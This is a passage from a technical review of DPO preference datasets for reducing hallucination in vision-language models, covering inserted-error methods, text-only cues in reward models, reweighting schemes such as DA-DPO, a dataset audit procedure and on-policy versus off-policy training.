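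For the new sentence, the program picks an object that the description doesn't mention but that often appears with the objects in the remaining sentences. It then writes an opening that names the object, such as "There is a table". The model completes the sentence using the question, the preceding text and this opening, but not the image. For a photograph of a man in a courtyard with a kite, the finished sentence described a table nearby, possibly for holding the kite.

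The newest of these methods, HalluVL-DPO (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026, *When Prompts Override Vision*), uses generated images and adds a check on their contents. GPT5-mini turns a caption into an image prompt and lists objects that the image should contain, along with plausible objects that it should not. Stable Diffusion 3 generates the image. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for a named object, then checks which of the listed objects are present.

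Khayatan and colleagues use these lists in several ways, two of which insert errors:

- **Inserted objects.** The model in training describes the picture. A program replaces one sentence, again favoring later ones, with a statement that an absent object is visible, and the model completes the description.
- **Inverted answers.** GPT5-mini receives a question about a present object and the correct answer, but no image. It writes a plausible answer that contradicts the correct one. If the lights on some skyscrapers are mainly blue and white, the rejected answer makes them red and yellow.

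The training mix of 20,000 samples contains roughly 2,000 pairs with inserted objects and 3,300 with inverted answers. Most of the remaining pairs contrast answers the model writes after correct hints about the objects in the picture with answers it writes after incorrect hints. When Khayatan and colleagues removed one type of pair at a time and kept the total constant, most removals mainly hurt performance on similar questions. But removing the inverted answers lowered performance on every benchmark in the comparison.

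### Three meanings of "text-only"

When researchers call such pairs text-only, they can mean that the two answers share an image and differ only in their text, that the writer of the error worked from text without seeing the image, or that someone could guess the chosen answer from the text alone. These properties are independent, as the following pairs show. The last two pairs are constructed for illustration.

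| Pair | Only the text differs | The writer did not see the image | The text reveals the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID: a person beside a lake or an ice field | Yes | No | No |
| HalluVL-DPO: blue and white lights or red and yellow lights | Yes | Yes | No |
| APASI variant: a man holding a kite or a car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One caption with its photograph and with a picture drawn from a caption that a text-only model altered | No | Yes | No |
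| "A man holding a kite" with a photograph and "a man holding a car" with a blurred copy, both written by a person who saw the photograph | No | No | Yes |

For comparison, Lu and colleagues tested a version of APASI that swaps object words and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In one example, it replaced "kite" with "car" and produced a man holding a car with long streamers, a description anyone can reject without seeing the image.

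The skyscraper pair shows that a writer who never saw the image can still produce an error that readers can detect only by looking at it. Without the image, red and yellow lights are as believable as blue and white ones. Sometimes the wrong answer is even more believable than the correct one. One worked example in Pi and colleagues' prompt changes an apple's color from black to yellow, and most people guessing from the text would pick yellow, the rejected answer.

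Giving the writer the image doesn't remove text-only cues. GPT-4V may insert errors in a recognizable style even when each error is sensible. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a dataset has such cues, because they can't determine this from a description of how the pairs were built.

### When the inserted error is true

A writer who can't see the image can't tell whether an inserted statement is false. APASI ensures only that the original description doesn't mention the object in the inserted sentence. Descriptions leave out things that are in the image, yet Lu and colleagues regard the inserted sentence as certain to contain a hallucination. If the image shows a courtyard with a table that the model didn't mention, an inserted sentence about the table may be accurate, and DPO would then teach the model to avoid a true statement.

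Researchers most want realistic errors, but these are also the most likely to be true of the image. An object that often appears with the ones named in the answer makes a realistic hallucination, and for the same reason it is more likely to be in the picture. Pi and colleagues run the same risk when they ask Vicuna for alterations that are common in reality. For example, a parked car is a believable addition to a description of a street, but the image may already show one because many streets have parked cars.

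Unlikely objects would be safer in this respect, but they train the model to avoid errors it rarely makes. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) found little overlap between the absent objects that GPT-4 invented for another dataset, such as a giraffe indoors, and the objects that MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl hallucinated.

Lu and colleagues compared several ways of producing the rejected answer. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each version of their 23,000 pairs and measured how many of its descriptions named an absent object:

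| Rejected answers used in training | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 51.0% |
| New sentence about an object that often appears with the others | 38.1% |
| New sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| New sentence with no object specified | 66.7% |
| Object words replaced, sentence otherwise unchanged | 49.6% |

Likely objects worked better than random ones, so any harm from accidentally true insertions was smaller than the benefit of realistic errors, at least for this model and this measure. Results can be worse when the insertions are less reliably false, as with the 66.7 percent figure. Without a specified object, the model continued the kite description by stating that the kite was flying high in the sky. Lu and colleagues judge this to be correct, so the pair had no hallucination to reject, and they blame such invalid pairs for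 the poor result. Another possible cause, which they didn't test, is that unguided sentences tend to stay with objects already named. Training against these sentences could then push the model towards naming new objects, which are more often wrong.

The detector in HalluVL-DPO reduces this risk for objects but doesn't eliminate it. When building a separate benchmark, Khayatan and colleagues found that no single confidence threshold for Grounding DINO reliably separated present objects from absent ones. In one image, the detector scored "handbag" fairly high because it had found a shopping bag. They added a vision-language model as a second check for the benchmark, but they mention only the detector when describing the training data.

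The detector also doesn't check attributes. It can confirm that the picture contains skyscrapers, but not the color of their lights. If the answer labeled correct is wrong about an attribute with only two values, such as whether a door is open or closed, inverting it always produces the true answer, and the pair's labels are backwards. If the attribute has many possible values, as color does, the altered answer will usually be wrong too, and the pair ranks two false statements.

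In POVID, GPT-4V saw the image, and Zhou and colleagues instructed it to write something incorrect. This should make it less common for an inserted "error" to be true of the image, but GPT-4V also misread images. The published procedure has no later step for a person or another model to confirm that the fishing poles, for example, are really absent.

### When the chosen answer is false

Zhou and colleagues treat the answers in LLaVA-Instruct as ground truth, although GPT-4 wrote them from captions and the coordinates of boxes around objects, without seeing the images. To build the dataset, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write as if it could see the image. Humans contributed only the captions and boxes, which already existed, and a few example answers for each type of question.

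Liu and colleagues show the captions and bounding boxes given to GPT-4 for a photograph of people with luggage in an underground garage. The vehicle is an SUV in two of the five captions and a van in another. GPT-4 described a black SUV with three people around it, on the left, in the middle and on the right, all working together to pack. The boxes can support these positions, but they don't record what each person is doing, so GPT-4 had to infer that from the captions.

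Of the 158,000 items, 58,000 are conversations, 23,000 are detailed descriptions and 77,000 are reasoning questions, such as what challenges the people in the garage face. Answers to the reasoning questions go beyond what is visible, so even someone looking at the photograph might not be able to tell whether they are true. If POVID's random sample has the same mix, almost half of its chosen answers answer reasoning questions.

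*HalluciDoctor* (2023) checked all 158,000 items for errors and found several types of hallucination. It used Grounding DINO to find objects and BLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, to judge attributes and relations, because COCO's annotations are incomplete. Both models can be wrong, so the results are good evidence that the answers contain errors but a weak basis for an exact error rate. A firm figure would require people to compare a sample of the answers with the photographs.

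Other sources of chosen answers have similar problems. A third of the answers Pi and colleagues used are descriptions by GPT-4V, which also hallucinated often in the human evaluation for *RLHF-V*. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their chosen answers may contain hallucinations and require only that the rejected answer contain more.

How much a false statement in the chosen answer matters depends on where it stands. Let the chosen answer consist of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and let the rejected answer be identical except that $s'_k$ replaces $s_k$. Write $\rho(s \mid c)$ for the logarithm of the trained model's probability of sentence $s$ after text $c$, divided by the reference model's. The text before sentence $j$ is $c_j$ in the chosen answer and $c'_j$ in the rejected one. Every term also depends on the same image and question. Since the probability of an answer is a product, the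 DPO margin is

$$\beta\left(\big[\rho(s_k \mid c_k) - \rho(s'_k \mid c_k)\big] + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L}\big[\rho(s_j \mid c_j) - \rho(s_j \mid c'_j)\big]\right)$$

The sentences before position $k$ cancel out of the margin because their words and context are the same in both answers, so a hallucination there has no direct effect on it. In later sentences, the words are the same but the preceding text differs, so the terms cancel only in part. A false statement in $s_k$ has its full effect, because training then favors one false sentence over another, or even over a true one.

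This may explain an otherwise surprising result from Lu and colleagues. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs whose chosen side was either the model's own description or an answer from LLaVA-Instruct. In both cases, the trained model named an absent object in 38.1 percent of its descriptions, even though about half of the model's own descriptions used for training had contained this error.

The cancellation has limits. APASI tends to replace late sentences, where the model hallucinates most, so many of its comparisons fall where the chosen answer is least reliable. In a one-sentence answer, there may be no text outside the alteration to cancel. If the chosen answer gives the wrong color for an apple and the alteration happens to give the right one, the pair trains the model to prefer the wrong color.

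### The case for inserting errors

The clearest advantage of inserting errors is that it takes little computing time and no annotation. Lu and colleagues built about 23,000 pairs in 163 minutes, nearly all of it on eight V100 graphics processors, an older type of hardware. Because APASI needs only images and standard requests for descriptions, they could expand the dataset to 130,000 pairs without any annotation. With the larger set, 23.2 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions mentioned an object absent from the image, down from 38.1 percent with the smaller set.

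Text corruption also controls what differs between the answers. In the pairs Khayatan and colleagues built for Qwen2-VL-7B by inserting objects, the chosen answers averaged 173 tokens and the rejected ones 172. When they instead gave the model a hint for only one of the two answers, the averages were 95 and 185. Training only on descriptions produced with such hints shortened the model's captions by more than 70 percent. Very short captions have few hallucinations but leave out much of the picture.

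The results in POVID also favor the method. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on several datasets and measured the share of captions that named an object absent from the image. That share was 66.8 percent before preference training. VLFeedback reduced it to 56.3 percent, the human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF to 54.0 percent, and the human corrections from RLHF-V to 44.6 percent. POVID's altered answers, without its noisy-image stage, reduced it to 39.6 percent.

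The datasets differ in size, questions and images, so this doesn't establish that inserted errors are better than human corrections. POVID's images come from COCO, which researchers commonly use to compute this score, so its pairs may simply suit the test. On POPE's yes/no questions, POVID's altered answers barely changed the score, from 85.90 to 86.04.

Pi and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same chosen answers with and without the rejected ones. Training it to imitate the chosen answers alone raised its score on MM-Vet, a general test of answering questions about images, from 31.7 to 33.3, while DPO with both chosen and rejected answers raised it to 36.8. The rejected answers therefore helped, but they included both answers with errors inserted by Vicuna and answers LLaVA wrote from noisy image features. In a separate run that used only the noisy-feature answers as rejected answers,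 the model scored 34.3. The gap between 34.3 and 36.8 may come from Vicuna's errors, a difference in the amount of data, or both.

Pi and colleagues also argue that an obvious difference between two answers makes the label more reliable, since even people disagree about answers of similar quality. But pairs that are too easy may be less useful for training. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90 percent of Pi and colleagues' pairs and held out the rest. They ranked the held-out pairs by difficulty, using CLIP scores and the probabilities a vision-language model assigned to the two answers. During training, implicit rewards stayed lower for the hard pairs than for the easy ones. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to easy pairs and blame it for a loss of general ability after ordinary DPO. The gap alone is weaker evidence than they suggest, because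 we would expect any model to do better on easier pairs.

APASI provides more direct evidence for keeping the difference between the chosen and rejected answers small. When 20 percent of the sentences in the rejected answers were replaced, LLaVA-1.5-7B named an absent object in 38.1 percent of its descriptions after training. When 60 percent were replaced, it did so in 46.4 percent, even though those rejected answers contained more inserted errors.

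## Telling the chosen answer from the rejected one without the image

One way to look for text-only cues in a preference dataset is to hide the images and test how often a model can still pick the chosen answer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, ran this test on three datasets: VLFeedback, whose answers GPT-4V ranked; RLHF-V, whose answers people corrected; and POVID, where GPT-4V inserted errors into existing answers. In all three, the wording alone was nearly enough to identify the chosen answer.

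### Reward models trained with and without images

The models in this study are reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. Li and colleagues built each one from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the reward. They froze the vision encoder and trained the rest for one pass through the data to fit the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons.

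A text-only version started from the same weights and was trained on the same questions and answers without the images. The test sets had 1,000 instructions from VLFeedback and 400 each from POVID and RLHF-V, and shared no images with the training sets. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
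|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by 1.2 points on average. On RLHF-V, the difference was six test pairs. On POVID, the text-only model got two of 400 pairs wrong. A person reading a single POVID pair without the photograph may have no reason to prefer a lake to an ice field, but a model trained on more than 16,000 such pairs can learn patterns in the writing that can't be seen in any single pair.

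The last row of the table shows models trained with the images. When Li and colleagues removed the images for the test, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on average, so these models had also learned to tell the answers apart by their wording. They may still have used the image when they had it, because if the image and the wording usually point to the same answer, a model can use both and still make almost the same choices without one of them.

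### Testing on another dataset

A cue that exists only in one dataset should stop working in another. Li and colleagues therefore tested each reward model, with images, on all three test sets:

| Training data | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on test pairs from their training dataset and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID was perfect on its own test set but slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A reward model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions, fewer than the other training sets had, averaged 78.8 percent on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3 percent for one trained on the full 79,000. The text-only models also did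 well on their own datasets and poorly on the others, which suggests that much of what they had learned was specific to each dataset.

The labels mean slightly different things in each dataset, which could also explain the drop. Li and colleagues assume that all three datasets share one standard of faithful and helpful answers. But in VLFeedback the chosen answer can be the less faithful one, while in RLHF-V it is always the one corrected for hallucinations. So even a reward model that interpreted every image perfectly could not match all the labels in both datasets.

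To isolate the effect of wording, Li and colleagues define a measure called Shortcut-Failure Degradation. They take a reward model trained with images and a text-only model trained on the same dataset, and test both on a new dataset. Shortcut-Failure Degradation is the accuracy of the model with images on the new pairs that the text-only model gets right, minus its accuracy on those the text-only model gets wrong.

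Suppose the text-only model is right about 240 of 400 new pairs. If the model with images is right about 80 percent of those 240 and 40 percent of the other 160, the measure is 80 minus 40, or 40 points. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, it would be about zero. In the six combinations of training and test data, the actual values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

So the models with images failed largely where the text-only models failed, and Li and colleagues conclude that text-only cues dominate their scores. The measure probably overstates this somewhat, because a wrong label or a very subtle difference would make both models fail and raise the measure even if the model with images did not use cues in the wording. One control would be to group the pairs by whether a second model trained with images got them wrong. If the gap was nearly as large, text-only cues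 could explain only a small part of the original gap.

### Length and irrelevant detail

The most obvious text-only cue is length. The chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5 percent of POVID's training pairs, 59.8 percent of VLFeedback's and 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's. Always picking the longer answer would be right about two thirds of the time in RLHF-V, and always picking the shorter one would do about as well in POVID.

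The POVID model may have done so badly on RLHF-V partly because the datasets have opposite length tendencies, so a preference for short answers learned from POVID is usually wrong on RLHF-V. But length can't be the whole explanation, since the RLHF-V model was right on 75.0 percent of POVID's pairs even though POVID's chosen answers are usually not the longer ones.

Li and colleagues also removed test pairs until neither the chosen nor the rejected answers tended to be longer. The accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly, so they must have been using other features as well.

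Li and colleagues found one such feature when they examined individual POVID pairs. When GPT-4V inserts an error, it often adds description that the question didn't ask for. In a constructed case, the question is what color a bus is, the chosen answer says it is red, and the rejected answer says it is blue and has a bicycle leaning against it. A model can learn from many pairs like this that unrequested detail marks the rejected answer. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded both answers in a pair, neither the text-only model nor the model with images scored the chosen answer higher. This single pair illustrates how a cue could work but doesn't show how many pairs contain it.

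They suggest that models learn such cues first because wording is easier to learn from than an image, which contains far more detail. To test this, they varied how many sub-images the model could divide a picture into. More sub-images improved the overall accuracy of the POVID and RLHF-V models on other datasets. But increasing the maximum from 6 to 12 hardly reduced Shortcut-Failure Degradation, so finer visual input was not enough to solve the problem.

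### Whether a model uses the cue

High text-only accuracy shows that the text in a dataset contains a cue to which answer was chosen, but a model trained on that dataset may use the cue heavily, a little or not at all. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, where they trained small scoring layers on top of frozen Qwen3-VL models. The chosen texts were captions from the web, and most rejected texts were altered copies of them. The two captions were the same length in about two thirds of the pairs, and the rejected captions were slightly shorter on average.

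Longer answers tended to get lower scores from the trained 2-billion-parameter scorer and higher scores from the 8-billion-parameter one. In repeated runs, the correlations between score and length were −0.57 and +0.44, respectively. On a group of benchmark pairs where length largely decides the result, the main 2B scorer was right 99.8 percent of the time and the 8B scorer 18.7 percent. The pairs came from the same source, so knowing the data was not enough to predict whether a model would score longer answers higher or lower.

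The same work gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble whenever chosen and rejected texts have different origins. Under idealized conditions, the best score for a text $y$ is approximately

$$s^*(m,q,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid m,q)}{\bar q(y \mid m,q)} + C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the text among chosen answers, $\bar q$ its probability among rejected ones, $\beta$ a scaling factor and $C$ a constant. A text twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gets a bonus of $(\log 2)/\beta$. The bonus is the same whether the text is more common among chosen answers because it is accurate or because of its length or its author's style.

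Li, Fan and colleagues tested the effect of differences in authorship by training a scorer to prefer human captions to captions that a Qwen3-VL model had written for the same images. The scorer chose correctly in only 36 percent of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, where guessing would give about 50 percent. When selecting the best of several captions, it favored those with more hallucinations in every test.

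Ranked and corrected datasets can have the same problem. The 85 percent text-only accuracies on VLFeedback and RLHF-V show that text corruption isn't the only source of cues. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), the chosen answers in MM-RLHF, which people ranked by hand, often come from the stronger models in the pool, and this may tie quality to those models' style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in reward models for text alone, which rely too much on length and formatting.

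Some of what a model learns from text is valid, however, because it can often judge whether an answer is clear, relevant or consistent with itself without the picture, and VLFeedback's ratings cover helpfulness as well as accuracy. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that preference data without images improves reward models for images and text, and *MSRL* (2026) reports similar gains from training on textual preferences before adding images. Some of the 85.4 percent on VLFeedback may therefore reflect sound judgments about the writing. This argument is weaker for RLHF-V and POVID, where the rejected answer is supposed to be worse because it misdescribes the image.

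Even the reward model trained on POVID helped select better answers. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in MMHal-V, a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge also sees the image, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. This raised the score from 3.26 to 3.43. We would expect no improvement if the reward model had responded only to cues unrelated to accuracy.

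The study also does not establish how far its results apply to DPO. DPO fits the same model of comparisons, so its training also rewards separating answers by their wording. But a reward model's new output layer can give a phrase a low score without affecting what the model writes, while DPO's implicit reward changes only when the model's probabilities for the words change. Testing directly how a text-only cue affects a DPO-trained model's answers would therefore require running DPO itself with the images removed.

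### Reweighting pairs that wording can settle

Li, Wen and colleagues argue that nobody can clean every cue out of a dataset, since people may not notice many of them. Their alternative is to change how much each pair counts. During training, they run two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. Writing $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss of the model with images on a pair and $\mathcal{L}_t$ for the loss of the text-only model, they multiply $\mathcal{L}$ by

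$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

They treat $w$ as a fixed number at each step, so training can't lower the models' losses by changing $w$. They discard the text-only model after training, so using the reward model takes no more compute than before.

Some made-up losses show what the weight does:

| State of the pair | Text-only loss | Loss with image | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
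| Only the text-only model has learned it | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Both models have learned it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Neither model has learned it | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Only the model with images has learned it | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

A pair's weight depends on which model fits the pair better. If the text-only model quickly learns to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one by wording, the pair nearly stops influencing the model with images, which is then less likely to learn the same cue. If the label is wrong and neither model can fit it, the pair gets no extra weight.

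With this change, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. Accuracy on the training dataset fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.2 percent, as we would expect if the models relied less on cues that work only on that dataset. Shortcut-Failure Degradation fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on the other datasets.

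The reweighted models also selected better answers when Li, Wen and colleagues repeated the test with 64 candidates. GPT-4o judged all the answers:

| Reward model used for selection | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
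| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting did better in all nine comparisons, though some of the differences are small. POVID's standard reward model made answers worse on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open questions about varied images, and RLHF-V's did the same on MM-Vet. Reweighting raised both scores above the starting point.

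Reweighting changes how much each existing pair counts, but it cannot add pairs that require the image. A dataset like POVID has few such pairs, since the text-only model gets nearly everything right. Li, Wen and colleagues also tested the method only on reward models, so the same benefit has not yet been shown in DPO.

### Reweighting easy pairs in DPO

DA-DPO, by Qiu and colleagues, does change DPO itself. It is a response to the overfitting to easy pairs that they saw in ordinary DPO. They estimate how easy a pair is from two differences between the chosen and the rejected answer: the difference in how well CLIP thinks the answers match the image, and the difference in the log probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns to them. They convert each difference to a value between 0 and 1 according to where it falls in the dataset, take a weighted average of the two values and add 1. The result,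 $\hat\beta$, is close to 1 for the hardest pairs and close to 2 for the easiest. It multiplies the DPO margin $M$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat\beta M)$$

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving easy pairs less weight, which is true only once the model has started to learn them. Differentiating the loss shows that a pair pushes the model with a strength proportional to $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta M)$:

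| Margin | Hardest pairs ($\hat\beta = 1$) | Easiest pairs ($\hat\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.036 |

At the start of training, the easiest pairs have twice as much influence on the model as the hardest. Above a margin of about 0.88, they have less influence than the hardest pairs, and it then fades quickly. The method limits further training on easy pairs but doesn't stop the model from learning them early.

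Both estimates of difficulty also use the image, so a pair they rate as easy isn't necessarily one that the wording gives away. A pair with an obvious text-only cue may count as hard if the visual difference is subtle. If the error is plain in the picture, a pair may count as easy even without such a cue, and DA-DPO then limits training on the kind of pair that teaches a model to use the image. The two kinds of easy pair do overlap somewhat, because LLaVA's log probabilities are sums over all the tokens in an answer. A long rejected answer tends to have a lower total, which makes the pair look easier.

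Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on Pi and colleagues' pairs. They report DA-DPO with a base $\beta$ of 0.2, so the effective value runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and averages about 0.3. Their main comparison is with DPO at 0.1. Since a higher $\beta$ alone can change the results, DPO at 0.3 is the fairer comparison:

| Training | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | Object HalBench answers with an absent object | SEED-Bench accuracy |
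|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 54.7% | 66.1% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.7% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 29.4% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| DA-DPO, effective $\beta$ of 0.2 to 0.4 | 28.0% | 39.7% | 64.8% |

Most of the improvement on AMBER comes from the higher $\beta$. DA-DPO's benefit is clearer on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of general image understanding, where it avoided most of the drop in score that ordinary DPO caused.

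Deleting easy pairs worked less well than reweighting them. After Qiu and colleagues removed the easiest half of the data, ordinary DPO reached only 52.2 percent on SEED-Bench. They also sorted the data by CLIP difference and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the hardest quarter named an absent object in 41.3 percent of its Object HalBench answers, compared with 52.7 percent for the model trained on the easiest. On AMBER, however, the models differed by little more than one point. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of the hardest pairs have a rejected answer that is correct, which would limit how much training should favor hard pairs.

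Li, Fan and colleagues also found little benefit in making pairs easier. Their 2B scorer picked the original caption in 82.0 percent of held-out pairs when they changed one word in each rejected caption, and in 99.6 percent when they changed every eligible word (13.6 on average). But its benchmark accuracy rose only from 67.3 to 68.1 percent on Multimodal RewardBench and fell from 70.9 to 70.7 percent on VL-RewardBench.

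### Auditing a preference dataset

These experiments suggest a check that a research group could run before training on a dataset, followed by another on the trained model.

1. **Train a text-only classifier.** Set aside several hundred pairs whose images don't appear in the rest of the data. Train a model to pick the chosen answer from the question and the two answers, then train another with the images included. Compare both with 50 percent and with each other. With 400 test pairs, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points. A high text-only score means that a cue is available. A score near 50 percent is reassuring only if the classifier is strong enough to have found one, so a small model that counts words isn't sufficient.

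2. **Match the pairs for length.** Count how often the chosen answer is longer, remove test pairs until neither side has an advantage, and test the text-only classifier again. If its accuracy falls to about 50 percent, length was the main cue. If accuracy stays high, repeat the test with other features, such as which model wrote each answer, how it is formatted and how much it says that the question didn't ask for. Read some of the pairs that the classifier gets right with the most confidence. Older tests of image understanding show why fluency and plausibility belong on the list. According to *SugarCrepe* (2023), models that never saw the image beat leading vision-language models at choosing the correct caption, because the false captions, often made from templates, differed so clearly from the true ones.

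3. **Set the cue against the truth.** Once a cue is known, write test pairs in which it points to the wrong answer. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a benchmark made this way, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote false image descriptions to include features that reward models tend to favor, while keeping the factual errors. For POVID, the equivalent would be to add accurate but unrequested detail to the correct answer and remove it from the wrong one. A model that relies on the cue will now choose the wrong answer.

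4. **Swap the images.** After DPO training, compute each held-out pair's margin with its own image, then again with an image from another pair, using the same image for the trained model and the reference model. If the margins hardly change, the model is separating the answers by their wording. If they shrink towards zero, it depends on the image, even if the text-only classifier scored highly. An unrelated image is a lenient test, because a model can pass it by registering only the general topic of the picture. A stricter version uses a similar image for which the rejected answer is the true one, such as a photograph of the same kind of bus in blue. The margin should then become negative.

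## Training answers that the model would not write itself

In many preference pairs, a person or a stronger model such as GPT-4V wrote at least one of the answers. Researchers call these answers off-policy, and they call answers written by the model in training on-policy. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold.

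The two definitions can conflict, because any long answer is improbable as a whole. If the tokens of a 100-token description have a typical probability of 0.63, the whole description has a probability of about $10^{-20}$, even if the model wrote every word.

### What can go wrong on each side of a pair

An off-policy rejected answer may contain errors that the model rarely makes, an objection that Yang and colleagues raise against text corruption. Suppose LLaVA wrongly adds a fruit bowl to 40 percent of its kitchen descriptions and a toaster to 1 percent. If GPT-4V inserts a toaster into the rejected answer, training that eliminates the toaster error corrects one description in a hundred. The fruit bowl error disappears only if the training generalizes to other invented objects.

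When the chosen answer is true but off-policy, training can make it many times more probable and still leave it too unlikely for the model to write. Training on such answers can also teach the model to guess, as imitation can.

Taking both answers from the model avoids these problems, but if every description includes the fruit bowl, the model cannot learn from any pair to leave it out. This is a common drawback of ranking, and Yang and colleagues see it as the weakness of RLAIF-V, an earlier method in which another model ranks the answers of the model being trained.

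An experiment on text-only models varied the two sides separately. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems. For on-policy answers, each model made eight attempts at a problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, wrote the off-policy rejected ones. GPT-4 then graded the trained models, and the last two columns show how often they earned the top grade:

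| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best when the chosen and rejected answers were both on-policy. For the 13B model, an off-policy rejected answer did more harm than an off-policy chosen one. The 33B model didn't show this pattern, and it did almost as well when both answers were off-policy as when both were on-policy.

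### OPA-DPO: fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues want to keep GPT-4V's corrections but make them more probable before DPO begins. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions about images from the RLAIF-V dataset, which already has a preferred answer to each.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the question and both answers. It grades each sentence of LLaVA's answer from 1 to 4 and rewrites faulty sentences with as few changes as possible.
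3. LLaVA learns to imitate the revised answers and the dataset's answers for two epochs.
4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and the reference model for DPO. The revised answers and the dataset's answers are the chosen ones, and LLaVA's original answers are the rejected ones.

The loss in the last step has extra terms that use partly masked images and discourage the chosen answers from becoming less probable. It also weights sentences by GPT-4V's grades. Yang and colleagues say they want to concentrate on the faulty sentences, but their published weights favor correct ones, falling from 2.5 for a correct sentence to 1.0 for a completely wrong one. The weighting seems to matter little, since removing it and a similar one for the masked images raised the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations only from 11.6 to 12.6 percent for the 7B model.

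To see what DPO does with off-policy answers, Yang and colleagues took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily and computed the average log probability of their tokens. DPO without the fine-tuning step hardly changed the distribution of these averages. With the fine-tuning step, the averages rose clearly. On the same answers, they measured how far the models had moved apart, as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per token:

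| Models compared | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO alone, against the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| After fine-tuning alone, against the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO, against the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO, against the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the divergence penalty prevents DPO from reaching off-policy answers. If so, DPO should have moved the model further once fine-tuning had made those answers more probable, but the last row of the table shows that it moved the model slightly less. A simpler explanation is that the learning rate for DPO started at $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ used at the start of fine-tuning.

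The benchmark results are stronger evidence for the method. The table shows the share of answers with hallucinations:

| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 55.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.2% | 28.0% | 21.4% | 31.3% |
| DPO alone | 22.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% | 32.7% |
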